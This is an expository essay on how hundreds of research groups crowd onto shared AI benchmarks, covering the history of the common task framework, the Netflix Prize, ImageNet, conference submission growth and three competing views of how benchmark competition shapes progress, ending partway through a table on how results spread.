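# Crowded AI benchmarks: how results spread when hundreds of groups work on one task

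## How many research groups come to work on the same benchmark

Research in artificial intelligence (AI) relies heavily on shared tests called benchmarks. Each has a fixed task, dataset and scoring rule, so anyone can use it to compare methods. For example, a group with a new program for recognising objects in photographs runs it on a collection that other groups have also used, counts the mistakes, and compares the total with theirs. Popular benchmarks attract hundreds of groups, and a few attract thousands. Most of these groups publish what they did, so others can soon build on their results. The crowding affects how quickly ideas spread, how far readers can trust the published gains, and which problems researchers take up.

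Suppose a test has 10,000 photographs, each showing one of ten kinds of object. Group A trains a program on a separate set of labelled photographs, runs it on the test, and gets 500 wrong answers, an error rate of 5.0 per cent. Three months later, Group B gets 460 wrong, or 4.6 per cent. Group B is now at the top of the leaderboard, a public ranking of methods by score. Its 4.6 per cent is the state of the art, the best score published so far.

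Group B announces its result in a preprint, a paper posted publicly before or without peer review, and Group A can read the method the next morning. If B's gain came from training a larger program for longer, B used more compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. A reader then can't tell from the two error rates alone whether B had a better idea or a bigger budget. B may also put the model's parameters online, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. The model is then open-weight, and A can start from B's trained model. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable ones at a given date, often keep the parameters private and sell access.

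### Speech recognition and the common task

Without a shared test, a claim of accuracy is hard to check. Around 1960, several American laboratories had methods for reading handwritten characters, but only the inventors had evaluated them. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024), a history of benchmarking, describes how two researchers at Bell Labs, Highleyman and Kamentsky, asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, put the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards, and tested other people's methods on them. Bledsoe and Browning had reported 78.4 per cent accuracy for their method, but it scored 19.6 per cent on the new characters. Other laboratories asked for the cards, and Highleyman offered to send them to anyone for the cost of copying and shipping. He warned that the set was incomplete and should be a temporary standard. Bledsoe tried again, training on 40 of the writers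 and testing on the other ten, which is probably the first recorded case of a split between training and test data.

That exchange involved a handful of laboratories. A form of competition that could include many more grew out of a funding problem in speech recognition. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, published a letter comparing the subject's appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and for most of the next sixteen years American funders stayed away. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, reconstruct what followed from archives and 45 interviews, some of them with the officials responsible. In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager with a small budget at DARPA, the US military's research funding agency, proposed a way for the agency to see immediately what its money had bought. Teams would compete to transcribe recordings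 that were new to their systems. The team whose system got the most words right would win the grant, and all the teams, including the losers, would have to share their methods.

The scheme's formal name became the common task framework. It organises research around shared data, one agreed score and open competition. Its critics called the contests bake-offs.

Charles Wayne, who had come to DARPA from the National Security Agency, ran the first contest in 1987 with two entrants. Raj Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon University entered a system built on hand-written rules, and BBN Technologies entered a hidden Markov model. This statistical method treats speech as a chain of unseen states, each with some probability of producing a given stretch of sound and of passing to the next state, and estimates these probabilities from recordings. Theoretically minded linguists had dismissed such models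 as "dumb engineering". BBN won, but so narrowly that it might have been luck. The following year DARPA invited five more teams, and the statistical model beat the rules decisively. Everyone involved knew that the measure was crude, since it ignored how common a word was and how much the sentence depended on it, but the results still settled, for this task, an argument that years of debate had not.

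Orr and Kang give a slightly different account, dating the return of funding to 1986 and crediting the framework to Wayne. The two histories agree on how the framework worked. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a neutral government body, made and distributed the test data, so no team graded its own results.

A laboratory that took part had to share its method, but it received everyone else's, and a newcomer has far more to receive than to give. Researchers complained about the loss of freedom, which one compared to being back in first grade, but they also took to the new way of working. Laboratories began to score their own systems every hour on data they had set aside, and some, as Orr and Kang note, joined the evaluations without any DARPA funding. Those unfunded entrants are an early sign of the modern crowd. With no grant to attract them, they must have come for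 the data, the comparison with other teams or the other teams' methods.

The model spread to neighbouring fields within a few years. In 1992 DARPA and NIST set up the Text Retrieval Conference, an annual series of workshops on common language tasks and datasets. In vision, researchers at Bell Labs reworked a NIST collection of handwritten digits in 1993 and released it as a public benchmark, MNIST. Academic conferences began to host contests without government involvement, and corporate sponsors came to rival DARPA and NIST and in places replaced them. According to Koch and Peterson, a state-of-the-art score eventually became necessary, though not sufficient, for publication at the main machine-learning venues. This gave even groups with no interest in contests a reason to use the benchmarks.

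### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006 Netflix, then a company that rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million to anyone who could beat its own film-recommendation program, Cinematch, by 10 per cent. Cinematch predicted how many stars out of five a customer would give a film. Netflix scored entries by root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and actual stars. Because the gaps are squared, one large miss raises the error more than several small ones adding up to the same amount.

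Netflix released 100 million ratings of 17,770 films by 480,189 customers, collected between 1998 and 2005, and held back about three million more for scoring. It posted results on one portion of these on a public leaderboard and kept results on the other portion private, so that nobody could tailor a model to them. According to Orr and Kang, the roughly 40,000 teams had more than 50,000 members from 186 countries, including doctoral students, established academics, professional engineers and hobbyists.

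Much of what attracted 40,000 teams was the data. In 2006, hardly any researcher outside a large company had worked with customer records on that scale, and these were free. The rest of the attraction was the leaderboard, which showed each team how far it was from the target and from the teams ranked near it. Participants described refreshing the page over and over in the last hours. The prize money does not explain a crowd of that size, since a million dollars divided among 40,000 teams is $25 each, for work that took some of them nearly three years.

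The contest ended in a series of mergers between teams, which the scoring rule explains. If two programs are equally accurate, and their errors average zero and have a correlation of ρ with each other, averaging their predictions multiplies the mean squared error by (1 + ρ)/2. Even at ρ = 0.9, where the two programs make mostly the same mistakes, the average has a root-mean-square error about 2.5 per cent lower than either program alone, which was a large gain when the target was a 10 per cent reduction. Teams therefore had more to gain from combining their model with a rival's than from competing against it, provided that the two models made somewhat different errors.

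BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, formed from the earlier teams BellKor, BigChaos and Pragmatic Theory, passed the Netflix Prize's 10 per cent mark on 26 June 2009. This opened a final thirty-day period, during which a large group of the remaining contenders pooled their models as The Ensemble. The two coalitions tied on the private ratings, and BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won the $1 million prize because it had submitted about twenty minutes earlier.

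The winning entry for the Netflix Prize combined 104 algorithms. Netflix never used it, since the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering work. By then the company was also streaming films and could observe what customers did instead of asking them for star ratings.

### What draws a crowd

A simple model fits these cases. One serious attempt at a benchmark costs a group *c* and has probability *p* of yielding a result worth showing, whose value to the group is *V*. Joining is worthwhile when *pV* is greater than *c*.

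Free data lowers *c* more than anything else does. One example is ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li's group released in 2009. Li and her student Jia Deng first estimated that labelling the pictures with undergraduate help would take more than 18 years, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. Hiring online pieceworkers cut this to two years but strained the laboratory's finances throughout. Other groups could download the finished set without paying for any of this work.

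Automatic scoring also makes it easier to enter. A computer can check 10,000 labels against an answer key in seconds, while a panel of human judges would need days and would have to be paid. In one recent contest on Kaggle, Google's platform for such competitions, entrants had to tell students' essays from machine-written ones. In December 2023, Orr and Kang found that 2,516 teams had submitted more than 38,900 entries, or about fifteen per team. Few teams would try that many times if they had to wait for human judges after each attempt. Sharing methods makes entry easier too, because an entrant can start from the best published system and change one part.

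The chance of success, *p*, depends on whether there is room left to improve and whether anyone sees how to use it. Li turned a smaller version of ImageNet into an annual contest in 2010. The data were free and the scoring was automatic, but only 11 teams entered. The winner barely improved on existing work, and the next year's contest drew fewer entries and produced another small improvement. Then in 2012 a team from Toronto entered a neural network (a program made of many simple units, with connections that training strengthens or weakens) that put the right label among its five guesses 85 per cent of the time, ten percentage points better than the previous winner. That result led the field to change its methods. It also raised everyone else's estimate of *p*, because it showed that there had been plenty of room to improve with the right tool. Groups can lose their reason to stay just as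 quickly. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) cites the 2021 AI Index, a yearly statistical report on the field, as evidence that gains on vision benchmarks were flattening while language models were outpacing the available tests of question answering.

Money is the most obvious part of *V*, the value of winning. Within months of the 2012 ImageNet contest, Google paid $44 million for a shell company consisting of Geoffrey Hinton and the two students with whom he had produced the winning entry. Most entrants can hope only for a publication or a job, but that is enough to attract them. The European Commission's *AI research* (2021) notes that careers and project funding may come to depend on a benchmark as its influence grows. Companies also gain publicity. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) argues that the benchmarks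 companies highlight serve market positioning more than measurement. That claim about purpose is harder to establish than a count of entries, but a firm with something to sell does gain more from a record than a university laboratory does.

The crowd working on a benchmark often keeps growing, even though each new entrant lowers the next one's chance of holding the record, because a result can be worth showing without being a record. Orr and Kang describe the usual path. A team picks a dataset because it is readily available, the team's model becomes well known, and reviewers then expect later teams to report results on the same data. Each later group then spends *c* to meet that expectation, whether or not it has any chance of first place.

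CIFAR-10 is the extreme case. It has small pictures in ten classes and a test set of 10,000, much like the example at the start. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* counts more than 15,000 papers with CIFAR-10 results, not including the many unreported runs behind each paper.

### Who sets the records

The figure for CIFAR-10 comes from Papers With Code, a free website that linked papers to their code and compiled leaderboards from their results. The site also provided the data for the most systematic study of groups working on the same benchmark, by Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021). *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks* took around 2,000 results from 25 popular benchmarks, an average of about 80 each, and connected each result to its paper. It then identified communities of researchers and institutions linked by more than co-authorship.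 Co-authorship alone would have missed many links, since groups that never write together may still follow one another's results on a benchmark for years. The study then tested hypotheses about the communities' activity, performance jumps and efficiency.

Communities were more likely to advance the state of the art if they persevered, spanned several institutions and included both universities and companies. The European Commission, whose Joint Research Centre took part in the study, adds that having a technology giant such as Google, Microsoft or Facebook in the community also made success more likely.

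The finding about perseverance may reflect the number of attempts, since a community that posts twenty results has twenty chances at the record and would set more records than a community with one result, even if all their attempts were of equal quality. The finding about large companies is also hard to interpret. A large company may bring compute or talent, or it may pick partners who were going to do well anyway, and comparing who won doesn't show which. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues warn against extending the results beyond the benchmarks they studied, which they chose for their popularity.

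Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also argue that results below the best score capture an important and useful part of the activity, though leaderboards tend to hide this. A method that comes fourth with a tenth of the compute may matter more to the next group than the winner does, but a ranking by accuracy alone doesn't reflect its efficiency.

The study describes a past period, when academic groups and company laboratories mostly competed on the same public leaderboards and large language models (programs trained on huge bodies of text) were not yet the main focus of competition. It drew on Papers With Code, a site that its owner, Meta, closed in July 2025. Anyone who wants to know which groups are working on which benchmarks must now piece it together from papers, company announcements and the separate leaderboards that individual benchmarks maintain.

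A group that starts work today also has many more benchmarks to choose from than one that started in 2010. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) compiled a registry of 248 benchmarks and evaluation datasets for language models, along with 418 distinct models released between January 2018 and February 2025. These totals don't show whether groups are spread evenly across the benchmarks.

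### The size of the crowd now

No register lists the groups working on a given benchmark, so the nearest available measure is the number of papers submitted to the large annual conferences, where much of the field publishes. Submissions to NeurIPS, one of the three main machine learning conferences, grew by a factor of 2.3, from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025). For the 2026 meeting, NeurIPS (2026) reports 477 workshop proposals, 454 of them valid, and calls this a significant increase on the year before.

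Computer vision has grown at a comparable rate. The Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026) reports 16,092 submissions to that year's main vision conference, 24 per cent more than in 2025 and more than twice as many as five years earlier. The organisers accepted 4,089.

The newest numbers for ICML and ICLR, the other two main machine-learning conferences, are less official. Voss (2026), in *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails*, reports on a study of reviewing that covered 24,661 submissions to ICML 2026, so the conference presumably received at least that many. In October 2026, Hiemstra (2026) wrote that ICLR 2027 had drawn 60,000 submissions and shared a table from another researcher, Denny Zhou. The table ends at 55,972, which makes sense only as the running total from 2013 to 2026. If the 60,000 figure is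 right, ICLR 2027 received more submissions than all the conference's previous years combined, as Zhou says.

These totals overstate the number of people working on popular benchmarks in some ways. Researchers commonly send a paper rejected by one conference to the next, so adding the conferences together counts some papers twice. One group may submit ten papers, and many submissions have nothing to do with any popular benchmark. Software that drafts papers may also explain part of ICLR's steep rise, in which case the number of papers has grown faster than the number of researchers. But conference submissions leave out company engineers who never publish and people who enter contests without writing up their work, as most of the 40,000 Netflix teams presumably did.

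A count of accepted papers gives a better idea of who these groups are. The researcher Dmytro Lopushanskyy went through the affiliations on all 5,356 papers accepted at ICLR 2026, and 鉅亨網's Chinese-language news report *AI研究格局巨變* gives his results. Mainland China accounted for 43.7 per cent, the United States for 31.9, Hong Kong for 7.7 and Europe for 5.3. Tsinghua University in Beijing had 332 papers, nearly as many as Stanford (177) and MIT (167) together. Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Tencent had 447 between them. In the much smaller selection of papers that the conference chose for oral presentation, American institutions led with about 40 per cent, and Chinese ones had about 30.

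## Three views of what the crowd does to AI research

Most people agree that AI has improved quickly while crowds gathered around its benchmarks, but they disagree about how the two are connected. The Stanford statistician David Donoho's *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) credits open competition, because it lets every group start from everyone else's latest work. Koch and Peterson grant that the competition was productive but argue that it left the field pursuing a single approach. A third view, which Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) supports most directly, is that the crowd matters less than it seems, because the best models depend on compute and a few companies can afford far more of it than anyone else.

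### Open competition drives progress

Donoho was writing ten months after the release of ChatGPT, when politicians and newspapers were asking whether company laboratories were close to building a machine cleverer than people. He thought progress was fast for a more ordinary reason. Researchers had begun to put their datasets online for anyone to download and to publish code that let a stranger rerun the whole computation, from the raw data to the final number. They also competed in challenges, Donoho's name for open contests on a shared benchmark. He uses the term frictionless reproducibility for the situation in which all of this takes almost no effort.

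The effort needed to reproduce a result matters a good deal. Suppose Group B from the earlier example, with its error rate of 4.6 per cent, publishes only a description of its method. Group A rebuilds the program from the paper and gets 4.9 per cent. A can't tell whether B exaggerated or the paper left out a step. Donoho recalls that researchers who worked under these conditions came to distrust almost everything other laboratories reported. If B publishes its code, A can reproduce the 4.6 per cent the same afternoon and spend the next day trying to improve on it.

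To support his case, Donoho points to research that lacks one of the three practices, where he says progress is noticeably slower. When people explore a dataset and share their data and code but have no challenge, others have nothing definite to improve on. Clinical researchers may agree on a task and share their algorithms, but confidentiality rules restrict patient records to a few credentialed people, so outsiders can't run the algorithms on them. In contests without shared code, competitors learn who won but not how. Donoho's examples are the Netflix Prize and some DARPA biometrics contests, which let entrants keep their methods secret.

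The Netflix Prize is an awkward example for Donoho. The teams reached their target in under three years, and they made up for the lack of shared code by merging. Either code sharing matters less than he supposes, or the mergers show how much the teams wanted to share code.

As a series of premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. When data, code and scoring are all open, a researcher can reproduce a rival's result within minutes and start changing it.
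2. This draws more people to a problem and gives them reason to trust one another's results.
3. People who build on one another's best work raise the score faster than the same people working separately.
4. Fields with all three practices have advanced quickly, whatever method they were using, and fields that lack one have lagged.

Conclusion: open competition, more than any particular method or company, explains how fast AI has improved.

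Donoho's boldest claim is in the words "whatever method they were using". He thinks other methods could still have produced many striking improvements if neural networks had not taken off in 2012 and the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, had not done so after 2017. Over several decades, challenges had already brought face, fingerprint, iris, voice and text recognition from poor to human-level performance using older technology. After 2012, companies put thousands of highly paid people and billions of dollars of compute into neural networks, and he expects that equal spending would have improved the alternatives too. He adds that researchers have since found designs that are easier to explain, much cheaper to run, and could have matched the winning ImageNet entry of 2012. If someone had entered one of those instead, companies might have invested in it.

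The historical part of this is solid, since the DARPA speech contests did improve a technology unrelated to today's networks. The rest is speculation, because nobody has spent billions on the alternatives. Koch and Peterson also say that other families of methods could not use graphics chips and very large datasets as fully. The claim also weakens Donoho's own argument, because if enough money would have improved any method, then money explains some of the progress that he credits to openness.

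Andrew Gordon Wilson, interviewed in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), values benchmarks for a different reason. He says neural networks carried a stigma before 2012, and it took striking results on a test everyone understood to change people's minds. Without ImageNet, the field might have needed many more years to adopt neural networks. Kyunghyun Cho, also interviewed there, saw nothing special in academic benchmarking and thought researchers could evaluate their work much better if they stopped trying to publish as many papers as possible.

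Statistical theory gives reason to doubt an assumption that Donoho and Wilson share, that a better score means a better method. A test set gives a fair estimate of how a model will do on new data as long as nobody has used it to choose the model, so statisticians advise researchers not to use it until the end. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) notes that even a simple strategy of choosing among models by their test scores can bias the result by an amount that grows with the square root of the number of models.

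Moritz Hardt, who wrote *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, points out in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that machine-learning researchers did the opposite of what the theory advised by putting their test sets on the internet and competing over them for years. He accepts the usual complaints that benchmarks narrow research, invite gaming, reinforce social biases and favour large companies, but defends them on their outcome: "They shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did."

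According to Hardt, the order of the models held up. Researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of messy web data designed to resemble ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs finished in the same order as on ImageNet. In general, though, a model's accuracy on one dataset doesn't carry over to another, so Hardt regards rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks. A reliable ranking is enough for Donoho's argument, because a researcher deciding whose code to copy needs to know who is ahead but not by exactly how much.

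Hardt also compares training on one dataset and testing on another to philosopher Michael Strevens's "iron rule" of science, that scientists must settle their disputes by empirical tests. *Position* (2025), a paper that objects to giving AI systems tests designed for people, reports this comparison and adds that this practice let people from many disciplines join in with few barriers. It accepts Hardt's defence for models trained on the same data and compared on related tasks.

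Language models usually fail that condition, as Hardt himself says. Their developers train them on huge collections of web text, so a weaker model may score higher because its training data happened to include more material like the test. Hardt suggests training every model on the same task-specific data just before comparing them. When a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, adding a weak model can also change the order at the top. Hardt's case is therefore much stronger for the image benchmarks of the 2010s than for the tests that companies quote today.

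A more basic weakness of the comparison between fields is that machine learning differs from clinical medicine in many ways besides these three practices. A program can return its score in hours, while a clinical trial may take years. A computer can check whether a photograph of a spaniel has been labeled correctly. Technology companies could also profit quickly from better recognition of speech and images, so they hired people to work on it. Computing power grew over the same period, and Donoho puts the world's total at perhaps 10,000 times its level at the start of the smartphone era. Comparing a handful of fields that differ in all these ways can't show how much the three practices contributed.

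Donoho doesn't address the objection in exactly that form, but one of his two replies to it is to compare a field with its own past. Work on speech and biometrics sped up after the contests began, though the subject matter had not changed. This is better evidence than a comparison with medicine, but DARPA's funding arrived along with its contests, so the funding may explain some of the speedup.

Donoho's other reply is about computing power. He concedes that what he calls "brutal scaling", the use of ever more data and hardware, worked for a decade, but he calls it a lucky bet with terrible returns. He says scores rose at best as a tiny power of the resources spent, and sometimes only as their logarithm, so that each tenfold increase in spending bought the same small gain. He argued that costs could not grow by another factor of a hundred or a thousand, and that an open community would overtake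 the companies once spending levelled off. The returns may still be as poor as he said, but spending has not yet levelled off. By April 2026, Epoch AI was describing an American data-centre programme larger than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme at their peaks.

Protein research is a harder case for Donoho's argument. Since 1994, biologists have held a contest called CASP about every two years, in which entrants predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. Donoho says that CASP followed all three practices rigorously and that predictions improved gradually. The large jump came when DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, entered with what he describes as overwhelming computational resources. He credits the jump partly to ideas and energy from machine learning, a field that had developed through open competition. But CASP already followed the three practices, so they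 can't by themselves explain the sudden jump.

### Competition narrows research

Koch and Peterson draw a different lesson from the same contest. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape very well, but it brought biologists no closer to understanding how the protein folds into that shape. Biologists must now decide whether to move on to other problems or keep working on an explanation. Koch and Peterson think AI research has been giving up understanding for better prediction in the same way since the late 1980s.

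They start from two ways of judging scientific work. In what they call organic evaluation, a few reviewers decide whether to publish a claim, and then the whole field decides over the following years whether to use it, with nobody in charge. Scientists weigh the claim's accuracy against its novelty, cost, simplicity and power to explain, and they may weigh these differently. In formal evaluation, a central body sets a test with a fixed task and measure, everyone uses the same procedure, and the result is immediate. Most sciences use both. A biologist studying how a bacterium behaves can wait years for colleagues to judge the work, but a doctor who wants to treat patients based on it needs a clinical trial.

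AI research began with organic evaluation, which worked badly. Koch and Peterson's first period runs from the 1956 Dartmouth summer workshop, where the field got its name, to the mid-1980s. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon tried to imitate human problem-solving, John McCarthy wanted machines that reasoned in formal logic, Marvin Minsky expected intelligence to emerge from many small modules, and Frank Rosenblatt built early neural networks. They disagreed about what a good theory should do, so they had no shared way to decide who was right. Computers were also too weak for anything beyond puzzles and toy worlds.

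DARPA paid for much of this without asking for measurable results. It gave MIT $2.2 million in 1963, and its policy then was to fund people and leave the projects to them. According to a history DARPA later commissioned, programme managers often could not judge the work, so they looked for clues in "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness" when grant-holders gave talks. Researchers competed by making promises. In the 1980s, companies spent heavily on expert systems, which are programs that reason from hand-written rules. When these failed to do what their sellers had claimed, investors and funders left.

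The second period, from 1987 to 2011, began with the DARPA speech contests. These made predictive accuracy the main measure of success, but Koch and Peterson find that other values survived. Pat Langley, the first editor of the field's first journal, asked for theoretical and psychological evaluation as well as experiments. Papers often included a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples. Theorists also valued efficiency and simplicity. In Leslie Valiant's 1984 framework, "probably approximately correct" learning, a method must, with probability at least 1 − δ, produce a rule whose error is at most ε, and the examples and computing time it needs may grow only moderately as ε and δ shrink. Vladimir Vapnik's statistical learning theory tied success on new data to the simplicity of the model. Several families of methods were popular in turn, and all stayed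 reasonably competitive because data and computers were scarce.

That balance ended with the third period, from 2012 to 2021. AlexNet, the winning ImageNet entry of 2012, had nearly the same design as a network from 1989, but training on graphics chips made for video games let its builders use 60 million parameters instead of about 10,000. Bigger networks and datasets kept producing higher scores, and tables of accuracy largely replaced learning curves. Only large companies could pay for networks and datasets of this size. In 2022, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion on AI research, compared with a little over $6 billion from the US government.

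A table of accuracies can hide how well methods work with little training data. Suppose method X reads 90 per cent of medical scans correctly after training on 1,000 examples and 92 per cent after 100,000, while method Y reads 70 per cent correctly after 1,000 and 95 per cent after 100,000. A learning curve would show a hospital with 1,000 labelled scans that it should choose X. The table lists only the results after 100,000 examples, so Y ranks first and the next group of researchers starts from Y. X might also have been able to give reasons for its readings, which the table would not show.

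Koch and Peterson's argument then has these steps.

1. When a record score is the surest way into the best journals and conferences, researchers have reason to pursue whatever raises the score.
2. The safest way to raise it is to take the current best method and change it slightly.
3. A method that learns from few examples or explains its answers gains nothing on the leaderboard by doing so.
4. Once larger networks reliably scored higher, the companies with the most data and hardware had commercial reasons to back the same approach.

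Conclusion: competition on benchmarks concentrates research on one approach, at the expense of others that are better in ways the score ignores.

Koch and Peterson call the outcome an epistemic monoculture. In farming, a monoculture can produce an excellent harvest while reducing the variety of plants. The objection they take most seriously is that AI research also produced excellent results this way. The field made its most dramatic progress after it gave up control over its own goals, and they say this was largely the reason for the progress. They even allow that work on commercial tasks may have brought the field closer to its founders' dream of general intelligence than free exploration did.

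Koch and Peterson reply that benchmark scores leave out most of the drawbacks. Large networks use a great deal of electricity. Their developers collect training data in ways that can violate privacy, and nobody can explain the networks' decisions well enough to correct their biases reliably. A field with one approach also has little to fall back on if that approach stops improving. Koch and Peterson decline to say whether monocultures are better or worse than basic science overall, and think the question has no answer.

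Their evidence for the narrowing itself includes 90,000 papers from 14 conferences between 1993 and 2018. Publications on neural networks rose sharply after 2013, while the number on other methods stayed roughly level. Because the field was growing, the share of papers on other methods fell, but this doesn't mean that the people working on those methods gave them up. The counts also can't show that benchmarks were the cause, since researchers would surely have moved towards a method that worked much better even without leaderboards.

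Koch and Peterson's second period also complicates the charge, because researchers developed a healthy variety of methods in the two decades after benchmarks came to dominate speech research in the late 1980s and spread from there. Benchmarks also helped outsiders defeat established approaches, first in speech and then in vision. Koch and Peterson do not blame benchmarks alone, and their account is most convincing when one approach keeps improving with size and rich companies can afford to scale it up. A single score then gives everyone else a reason to adopt the same approach.

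The complaint is still current. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should value ideas above small gains on a leaderboard. It cites Koch and Peterson and adds that using a different test set can change which method looks better.

In *State-of-the-Art*, Alexander Campolo (2025) considers how benchmarks affect researchers' sense of time. One of his two hypotheses is that benchmarks reduce conflict in a field prone to disputes. Researchers who get a clear score every time they change a program have less reason to argue about theory. Campolo notes that outsiders usually impose numerical standards on experts they distrust, and that speech researchers were in a weak position when they first accepted the contests. But they came to enjoy the scoring. Mark Liberman, a linguist who worked in the field at the time, compared the cycle of training and testing to a gambling game and called it addictive.

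Campolo's second hypothesis is about how researchers picture the future. Eighteenth-century writers wrote of the "present state of the art", and he thinks the phrase still has that sense. Each record replaces the last, and when scores approach the maximum, researchers design a harder test and start again. They come to expect more of the same kind of improvement. Campolo calls this picture of the future conservative because it is a series of better presents with no particular destination.

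These are hypotheses in a short commentary, and Campolo doesn't test them with interviews or counts. Donoho gives an anecdote that fits them. A doctoral student told him about a 2023 Stanford computer science class on what happens when new data differ from the training data. The reading list began with a paper on statistical theory that had more or less founded the subject about twenty years earlier. The students disliked it because they didn't know how to tweak a theoretical model, and they complained that such work might take years to publish and would find no readers. One class is weak evidence, but the students were judging research by how soon they could use it, as Campolo would expect. Donoho predicts that researchers will forget much of the older work. He also concedes that they neglect decision trees and similar methods partly because the shared code for neural networks is more polished,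 even though the older methods often suit data in ordinary tables better.

### Compute and a few developers set the pace

Donoho, like Koch and Peterson, treats the way researchers compete as a main cause of what happened. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, starts from the companies' budgets. It reports that in 2025 the American developer Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. In its essay, Epoch AI considers whether developers with so much less compute can compete at the frontier by using it more cleverly.

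A trick that every developer copies can improve everyone's models without helping anyone catch up. Suppose a rich developer has 100 units of compute and a poor one has 10. If both adopt a published trick that makes each unit three times as productive, they have the equivalent of 300 and 30 units, and the rich developer still has ten times as much. If model scores rise by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in effective compute, the trick raises both developers' scores equally. If only the poor developer used the trick, the ratio would fall to 100 against 30, but it would return to ten as soon as the rich developer copied it.

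Some techniques help groups with more compute the most. Epoch AI gives the transformer as an example, because its advantage over older designs grows with training compute.

A poorly funded developer could still get ahead by finding tricks faster than its rivals and keeping them secret. Epoch AI doubts that this happens often, since finding tricks takes compute too. A method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so a developer has to test it, and such experiments take up most of the compute at AI companies. Copying doesn't remove the need for experiments either. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. Even a developer that understood a rival's method on the day of its release would need months to train a model with it.

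Put as premises, the view is this.

1. A model's abilities depend mainly on how much compute its developer has and how efficiently the developer uses it.
2. A trick that every developer copies raises everyone's efficiency and leaves the ratio between them as it was.
3. Developers with more compute can run more experiments, so they are at least as likely to find the next trick.
4. Copying runs both ways, because rich developers read academic papers, study open-weight models and hire researchers from smaller rivals.

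Conclusion: the developers with the most compute will stay in front, and the pace at the frontier will depend mainly on what they spend.

Epoch AI argues only for the first half of that conclusion. Its essay is about who can compete at the frontier, not how fast the whole field moves. In the arithmetic above, compute decided which developer was ahead, but the trick tripled what both could do. If most tricks come from an open crowd, Donoho could be right about why the field moves quickly, and Epoch AI could be right about why the same companies stay in front.

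The claim that compute also sets the pace needs evidence that most gains come from size, or that most of the important tricks come from the companies with the largest budgets. Koch and Peterson provide some support for the first, finding almost no major changes in neural network design between 2017 and 2021, a period of rapid progress. Epoch AI provides some for the second, since Google and OpenAI produced modern language models, the "scaling laws" that relate performance to size, and the first models trained to reason at length before answering. But the same companies could also pay for the most sought-after researchers, so this list of inventions can't separate the effect of compute from the effect of talent. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

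There are also counterexamples. AlexNet came from a professor and two students. DeepSeek found ways to reduce the memory a model needs and to make training by trial and error cheaper. Epoch AI acknowledges that a shortage of compute may encourage this kind of work, because a risky idea that fails in a small training run wastes much less compute than one that fails in a huge run.

Epoch AI considers distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, the most serious challenge to its argument. Ordinary techniques help leaders and followers alike, but distillation helps followers most because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI calls the evidence patchy and guesses that distillation may reduce the compute a developer needs by a factor of several, though probably not ten. A small model can't absorb everything a large one can, and a distilled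 model may do well mainly on the tests its developer had in mind. The leading companies can also keep their best models to themselves or sell access only to chosen customers. Epoch AI's overall conclusion is tentative, and it says a large enough breakthrough in methods could overturn it.

### Where the views differ

The three views lead to different expectations on five questions. Their holders state a few of these expectations outright. Donoho expects other groups to surpass any laboratory's achievement very soon, and Koch and Peterson expect open-weight models to trail those of the largest companies for as long as size matters. The other entries in the table are inferences from the premises above.

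| Question | Open competition drives progress | Competition narrows research | Compute sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast do results spread? | Within days or months where data and code are open, and much more slowly where they are not | Quickly for changes to the dominant method, slowly for anything else | Ideas spread quickly, but putting them to use waits on experiments and long training runs |
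| Does sharing results during a race speed progress? | Yes, scores rise faster when competitors can reuse one another's work | Yes on the chosen score, but competitors try fewer kinds of solution | Somewhat, but larger budgets account for more of the gain |
| Are the reported gains real? | Mostly, since better methods keep their rank on new data even if exact scores fall | On the scored task, yes, with little gain in explanation or efficiency | Yes, but many differences between methods shrink when each gets the same compute |
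| Does the shared task steer the field? | Only loosely, because any method that scores better can displace the leader | Strongly, with work gathering on a few datasets and one family of methods | Yes, towards tasks that reward size and suit the companies that can pay for it |
| Does fast copying keep rival developers level? | Yes, leads are short and outsiders catch up | It makes their methods alike, but those with less data and compute stay behind | No, followers stay behind unless the compute gap narrows or distillation makes up for it |

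## How fast results spread

On all three views, ideas in AI travel quickly. The views differ on how long a group needs before it can use another group's idea, and the answer depends on which step is timed. Suppose Group B posts a paper on its 4.6 per cent method on a Monday. Group A reads the paper on Tuesday, reruns the code by Friday, builds the method into its own program the next month and cites the paper six months after B posted it.

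| Stage | Usual measure | What the measure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Posting | Date of the preprint | How long the group had the result before posting it |
| Reading | Downloads, mentions on social media | Whether readers did anything with it |
| Rerunning | Published replications (independent attempts to get the same result) | Failed attempts, which few groups publish |
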